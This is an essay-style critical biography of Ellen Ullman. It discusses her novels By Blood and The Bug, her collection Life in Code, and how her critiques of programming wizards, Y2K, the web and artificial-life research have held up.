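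### Away from computers and back

Ullman was tired of writing for two kinds of reader. In 2003 she told Gant that her next novel would have "no computers" and would probably concern adoption, identity, genetics and the Holocaust. She later came to see technical material as a crutch and cut back the science. The novel, *By Blood*, appeared in 2012. It is set in San Francisco in the 1970s, where a professor on leave rents an office next to a psychotherapist's and listens through the wall to a patient who is looking for her birth mother. The patient, like Ullman, is adopted. The novel also made the *Times* list of notable books.

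After *By Blood*, she swore never to write about technology again. Her editor, Sean MacDonald, wrote that he could understand why, as a human being, she would want to be rid of the label, but that as a reader he selfishly wanted more. In a discussion with Lebkowsky on the WELL, she said that *Life in Code* (2017) came out of a battle, both with MacDonald and within herself.

The book combines new pieces with older ones from as far back as "Out of Time", including columns she had written for *The American Scholar*. She revised some of them heavily. She thought *Wired* had edited her 1999 article on the Y2K problem so badly that she had asked the magazine to take her name off it, and she printed a much-changed version in the book. She planned the collection as a kind of stop-motion history of programming and the internet, but it had a gap of about a decade when she had been busy with *By Blood*.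 When she told MacDonald, he asked, "Is there an essay in that?" She wrote "While I Was Away", about being absorbed in a novel set in the 1970s while other people were getting iPhones.

The *San Francisco Chronicle* named *Life in Code* one of the best books of its year. Rahel Aima was less enthusiastic in Bookforum. She found it often pedantic and missed the thrill of *Close to the Machine*, which had made the reader feel present among the programmers. Some loss of that kind was hard to avoid, since Ullman had stopped working as a programmer years before. Aima still thought Ullman excellent when she wrote about small, close things, such as the changing visitors to a park near her home, and Aima began learning Python a few weeks after finishing the book.

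Ullman's latest publication appears to be the introduction to *You Are Not Expected to Understand This* (Bosch, 2022), a collection of essays about 26 pieces of code that changed the world. The title is a famous comment in the Unix source code. One contributor explains how programmers long ago built university databases to accept only two genders, according to Princeton University Press' *Torie Bosch at The Royal Institution*. Ullman was a good choice to introduce a book about the people behind such decisions.

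### What the English degree put on the page

Ullman's training as an English major is easiest to see in *The Bug*. Roberta Walton is named after Robert Walton, the explorer whose letters frame Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and Ullman quotes one of those letters at the head of a section. She was surprised by how few people noticed. The novel also refers to Kafka, *Madame Bovary* and *Middlemarch*. Like Ethan, a scholar in *Middlemarch* wears himself out on his work, a "Key to All Mythologies" that he will never finish.

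Readers can miss all of these without losing much, but the novel's construction matters more. Roberta tells the story sixteen years later, which gives it meaning but could easily remove the suspense, because she knows how it ends. Ullman therefore moves between Roberta's voice and close third-person scenes in which Ethan doesn't know the ending. The critic Laura Miller, who had also contributed to *Resisting the Virtual Life*, told Ullman that she didn't need to justify the switch and suggested opening at the airport. Ullman had approached a similar problem from the reader's point of view in her *Macbeth* thesis, though she has not drawn the connection herself.

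In her essays, the influence is harder to separate from that of her later reading. Her model was Cynthia Ozick, an American novelist and essayist she called "passionately smart". Ullman wanted an essay to be a "thought-story" that shows how the writer reached an idea. "Out of Time" already does this, starting with a feeling and reaching the argument later.

Programming also influenced Ullman's prose, although she has denied it. The best pages of *The Bug* take their rhythm from working with a compiler and debugger, which she knew from experience. In The Rumpus' *Ellen Ullman Interview*, she said that a writer in the equivalent position would be "battered with reviews" every time she saved a file. Ullman already had her English degree in the 1980s, when editors were turning down her stories.

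## What did she criticize in computing, and how has it held up?

Ullman wrote in Salon that people build computers the way they build cities, "over time, without a plan, on top of ruins." She had seen this in the spring of 1998, when she went out to buy an upgrade to Windows NT and came home instead with Linux, an operating system modeled on UNIX that volunteers had been writing and sharing since 1991. To install it, she first removed Microsoft's software from her machine. When she switched the machine back on, she got a baffling error message about BASIC, a language the earliest IBM PCs had carried in permanent memory. The start-up code on her much newer machine still tried to run it. She also learned that just after midnight on December 31, 1999, the clock would reset to 1980, the year from which PCs counted.

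### Wizards

Ullman's essay "The Dumbing-Down of Programming" mainly criticized the wizard, a series of dialog boxes that writes code for the programmer. Microsoft's AppWizard took six clicks and three minutes to produce a working program with windows, menus and printing. It also produced 36 class definitions, the blocks of code that describe a program's parts. Ullman could have read them all, but the tool encouraged her to look for comments marked TODO and fill in the gaps. She thought a programmer who worked this way would be helpless when something broke.

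She ended the first part with a good objection to her own case. An engineer who already understands the technology may lose nothing by letting a wizard handle it, since the tool only stores what the engineer knows. In the second part, also in Salon, Ullman replied that code stores only the solution, not how the programmers understood the problem or which other solutions they rejected and why. Once those people leave, their successors can run the program but can't rethink it. Her example was the American air traffic control system. IBM had told the government that there was no one left who understood the inner workings of its host computer. Ullman called the system "soon-to-fail", and the phrase is still in the 2017 book, although air traffic control got through the new year without serious trouble.

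Ullman conceded that some hiding of complexity is useful and inevitable, which leaves open how much is too much. UNIX and C also hide a good deal, since someone writing in C rarely thinks about where the processor keeps each number. Ullman drew her line close to the level at which she had trained. Her argument is stronger when it concerns whether programmers can read the code they depend on. She told Arnow that they had to rely on more and more code they couldn't inspect, and compared this to a doctor operating through a little opening. Linux at least let them read the code, though she admitted that a reader can absorb only so much from thousands of lines.

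Her main evidence was the project on which UNIX programmers rescued a Windows team's code. In 1998 she wrote that the UNIX programmers were "accustomed to having to know", while *Life in Code* describes them as "accustomed to not knowing". The later wording seems to say the opposite, but it probably describes debugging better, because the team needed patience with a program that nobody yet understood.

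### The year 00

The Y2K problem gave her a much larger example of code that was still in use after its programmers had stopped paying attention to it. Her chapter on it is dated 1999–2000 but differs greatly from the *Wired* article she had disowned, so it is an unreliable guide to exactly what she thought before the deadline.

Programmers had stored 1998 as 98 because memory was scarce and every program they wrote would run in years beginning with 19. Ullman objected to calling this a bug, since they had done it deliberately and for a sensible reason. The trouble came when programs compared years. For example, a program might stop with an error whenever the new year was less than or equal to the current one. At the end of 1999, the new year would be 00 and the current year 99, so the program would stop.

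She visited people who were repairing such code. One, whom she calls Jim Fuller, had worked as a programmer for more than thirty years, mostly at the Federal Reserve, and was now fixing programs he had probably written himself. Where the source code was missing, his team turned the binary code back into assembler and edited that. He described this calmly, then mentioned that his colleagues were shopping for shotguns. They had their own system under control, but they didn't know what other organizations were doing, and few would tell them.

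At Texaco, engineers showed her a metal box the size of a paperback that measured the flow through a pipeline. They set its clock to ten seconds before the year 2000 and waited. The date became "01/01/:0". (A colon follows 9 in the standard character code, so the box had probably tried to display the year 100.) The central computer then rejected the meter's data as out of date. If Texaco lost contact with its field devices for four hours, the law required it to shut down its wells. Two men from a railroad had found a cheaper fix for their own network by setting its clocks back to 1972, when the days of the week fell on the same dates as in 2000.

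Nothing serious happened on the night of Y2K. Ullman credited the programmers, and told Knowledge at Wharton that she wished the small local failures had received more publicity, so that people would know Y2K hadn't been a hoax. The quiet night is weak evidence that the programmers prevented a disaster, because it would also have been quiet if the danger had always been small. The Texaco test is better evidence that the danger was real, since she watched a device fail. But it doesn't show whether failures would have spread from company to company, which was her larger fear.

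### The museum of me

Ullman thought the web industry was telling people that they hardly needed anyone else, even as Y2K reminded companies how much they relied on strangers. In the fall of 1998, she saw a billboard in San Francisco for a maker of chip-factory equipment, announcing that the world really did revolve around "you". She developed the argument in a keynote at the University of Vermont in October 1999, and *Harper's* published a version in May 2000. In *The Museum of Me*, she compares following links to dreaming, which can absorb the dreamer but mean little to anyone else.

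She worried about disintermediation, the removal of go-betweens such as shops, librarians, editors and journalists as people deal directly with websites. Companies first had to persuade customers that go-betweens were incompetent or out for themselves, and then to present self-service as freedom. She expected that only the very rich would still be served by people. Somebody would still have to pack and deliver each order, so society would divide between people who could stay at home and people who brought them things. She also doubted that customers would choose better alone. When her bathroom faucet leaked, she spent weeks looking at hundreds of faucets online and still didn't have one, whereas a plumbing-supply shop would have shown her six or eight.

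The political part of her argument is that the web made strange beliefs easier to hold. Before the web, she wrote, someone who wanted to live entirely among fellow believers had to move to a desert or a compound, and the discomfort put most people off. Now they could do it from an easy chair. She thought democracy needs people who can't avoid one another and therefore have to compromise, and that culture similarly needs shared experience. The director of San Francisco's Museum of Modern Art had told a man in his audience that he could create "the museum of Bill" on the web, and Ullman wondered what Bill would then have to discuss with anyone else.

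Ullman wrote at least some of the passage on private belief years after 1998, the date on the chapter in *Life in Code*, so it is less farsighted than it looks. The chapter mentions a website claiming that Saddam Hussein's weapons still lay hidden under the sand, which must date from after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the Vermont keynote and the *Harper's* article still place her main argument well before Facebook.

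Her prediction about go-betweens was half right. Many travel agents and local shops lost their business, but Google, Amazon and Facebook took over the sorting and recommending, for far more people than any librarian or critic had ever served. By 2017 Ullman was describing Facebook as a controlling medium. Her Linux essay also contains a counterexample to the idea that the web isolates people. After a dispiriting industry party, she went home, logged on and found programmers around the world reviewing one another's code, and she was glad of their company. They had a job to do together, which may be why the web didn't isolate them.

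### Who decides what gets built

At a Y2K conference, the economist Edward Yardeni told an applauding crowd that the world's computer systems had developed without "adult supervision". Ullman was too angry to speak. She wrote that managers, corporate officers and venture capitalists, not programmers, choose which systems a company replaces. In her 2017 discussion with Lebkowsky, she called funding the ultimate driver of computing and said that the people who controlled it were overwhelmingly very rich white men and were getting younger.

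She told Literary Hub that investors choose young male founders, who look for young male managers, who look for young male programmers. Y Combinator, a leading source of early money for startups, asked applicants their age. One founder told his human resources department that he wanted a vice president under 26. He learned that this was illegal, but the company hired a man under 26 anyway.

Ullman thought this mattered to everyone because people build their values into software, sometimes without noticing. She gave few examples of a specific prejudice becoming a software feature. Another writer in the collection she introduced describes university databases that accepted only two genders, an example that supports the point better than most of Ullman's own material.

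Mark Bernstein, a software designer, objected in a 2013 reply to Ullman's newspaper piece that women already led parts of computing when she entered it. Her own memories of female colleagues in her first job partly support him, though she met fewer women as she moved closer to the machine. Both accounts can be true, because a field can have prominent women while many of its engineering teams have none. Still, Bernstein's objection counts against any suggestion that computing was simply closed to women and later opened. Jon Lebkowsky made a smaller correction after Ullman noted that the South by Southwest festival had cancelled a panel on women in gaming because of threats. He pointed out that the festival, after an outcry, held a full day of sessions on online harassment.

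As a remedy, she wanted the general public to learn enough programming to understand that people write algorithms and can change them. She didn't expect everyone to become a professional, and she told Knowledge at Wharton that coding should supplement the humanities, history and science. She went to meetings of groups that teach women to code and found the teaching uneven. She reported thousands of such meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area, but only one in the Bronx and virtually none in the small cities she checked.

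This remedy doesn't fit her diagnosis very well. If investors and executives decide what gets built, new programmers with different values will mostly carry out those decisions, as Ullman had argued when she defended programmers over Y2K. She acknowledged the difficulty, telling Literary Hub that a "small army of new programmers" couldn't rid society of the harm, though it would be a start. In her discussion with Lebkowsky, she argued, with the failed dairy-farm video in mind, that code brings social change only when strong political groups take it into their own hands. Learning to program might help such a group question a company's claims, but the group would have to get its power from somewhere else.

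### Robots, a cat and a dinner guest

Ullman applied the same suspicion to research on artificial life. In Marginalia's *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman* (2002), she said that the definition of "alive and sentient" was "much too important to leave to engineers". She was then writing "Programming the Post-Human", which *Harper's* published that October.

In the essay, Ullman examines how researchers used machines to explain people. In 1969 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, grouped minds and computers together and proposed studying computers the way one would study rabbits. She found this circular, because engineers had built the computer to do what people do badly and were now treating it as a model of the mind. Later researchers looked to ants, whose simple interactions produce a complicated colony, and hoped that intelligence would emerge from enough simple parts. Others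 wrote programs that copied themselves and evolved, and called these programs alive.

She noticed that these theories resembled the software of their day. Researchers described the mind as a large single block of logic when programs were written that way, then decided that it emerged from small pieces after programmers began building from small pieces that send each other messages. The observation is clever, but her own account of the history complicates it, because she traces the ant idea to the same book by Simon, long before the programming style that supposedly inspired it became common.

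Ullman's alternative starts with the body. Cynthia Breazeal, who built a robot with simulated moods called Kismet, grew impatient with her questions and asked whether something had to eat and go to the bathroom to be alive. Ullman eventually decided that maybe it did. She thought intelligence had evolved to serve creatures that get hungry and can die, and that a machine with nothing at risk couldn't feel fear. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, asked her what consciousness was good for. She answered that helpless infants survive by telling one person from another, and that a sense of self grows out of recognizing others. Brooks thought about this and replied that none of his lab's robots could recognize their own kind.

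The writer Steve Talbott was sympathetic but, according to Mars Hill Audio's *Imagining our selves in the image of our devices*, couldn't see how she had clearly separated her view from that of the researchers she criticized. He had a point. If consciousness evolved because it does a useful job, an engineer can reply that a machine might do it too. Only her claim about bodies and death answers that reply, and she asserts it more than she argues for it. She also treats sentience as a property of mammals, although crows and parrots recognize individuals and lead complicated social lives.

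One of her engineering arguments has aged badly. She wrote that more computing power wouldn't produce intelligence, because reliable software kept getting harder to write even as chips got faster. Machine learning largely avoided this obstacle because its developers fit a system to data instead of writing out each rule. Programs now hold long, emotionally fluent conversations, a large part of the social simulation she thought was further off than researchers realized. These conversations don't settle her main question, which was whether such programs feel anything.

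After meeting Brooks, who had told her that people were just "a bunch of tricks", Ullman bought a cheap plastic robot cat as a joke. It whimpered when she ignored it, and she soon found herself getting up to stroke its head. Then her real cat, Sadie, came for attention, and Ullman briefly wondered whether Sadie was a trick as well. In "Is Sadie the Cat a Trick?" she answers by describing Sadie's habits. Sadie used to leave a warm bed to wait by a cold heater at the hour when Ullman started writing. This shows that Sadie had learned a routine and perhaps wanted company. Ullman calls it love, though she doesn't claim to have proved it.

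In "Dining with Robots" (*The American Scholar*, September 2004), Ullman imagined inviting a robot to a lavish dinner. The idea came from the only programming course she ever took, where the instructor compared a program to a cake recipe. It took her about twenty-four years to notice that machines don't eat. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. Ullman instead asked what would please a robot, and whether recognizing its pleasures would let her think of it as sentient.

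The pleasures she came up with were standardization and consistency, which she had found in a supermarket where bar-coded packages passed beeping scanners. She feared that people were becoming like robots. This is a weak test of sentience, because a scanner takes no pleasure in a bar code. The people who benefit are those who run the supermarket. Ullman came close to saying so in 2017, when she told Literary Hub that technology has no agency and that humans create it.

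### Programs that write programs

That year she also warned that people were losing agency to machine learning. She described it to Knowledge at Wharton as programs that write programs that write programs, until the original authors may no longer know what is happening. The description is loose, because machine learning doesn't require a chain of programs. People usually write one program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the data. But nobody chooses the individual numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal why the system gave a particular answer.

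Ullman's conclusion has held up better than her description. Developers can probe a trained system for clues about how it produces its results, but they still learn much less than a programmer can by stepping through ordinary code. This also limits what demystifying code can achieve, because someone who learns to program can ask who chose the data and the goal but can't simply open a trained system and read its rules.

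She was less accurate about Facebook, which she called "a big ball of algorithms" in her discussion with Lebkowsky. One participant replied that, according to a senior employee he knew, junior staff and contract workers in India enforced the company's rules on posts. Another participant thought her point about agency was sounder than her talk of algorithms, since people can carry out algorithms too.

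Ullman also worried that automation had reached programming itself. She was thinking of the easiest tasks, and mentioned tools that write tools that create web pages. AI systems now write much of the code at leading technology companies and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The AppWizard problem of 1998 has returned on a larger scale, because a person can now get a working program from a written request without understanding any of the code.

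She was more skeptical about driverless cars. In her October 2017 discussion with Lebkowsky, she wrote that they would come, but "not soon on a mass basis", because they needed fresh lane markings, live data from cities about road work, and a common way for different makers' cars to communicate. She also trusted human drivers to sense when another car was about to cut in. Nine years later, Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, relying on its own maps and sensors instead of the infrastructure she described.
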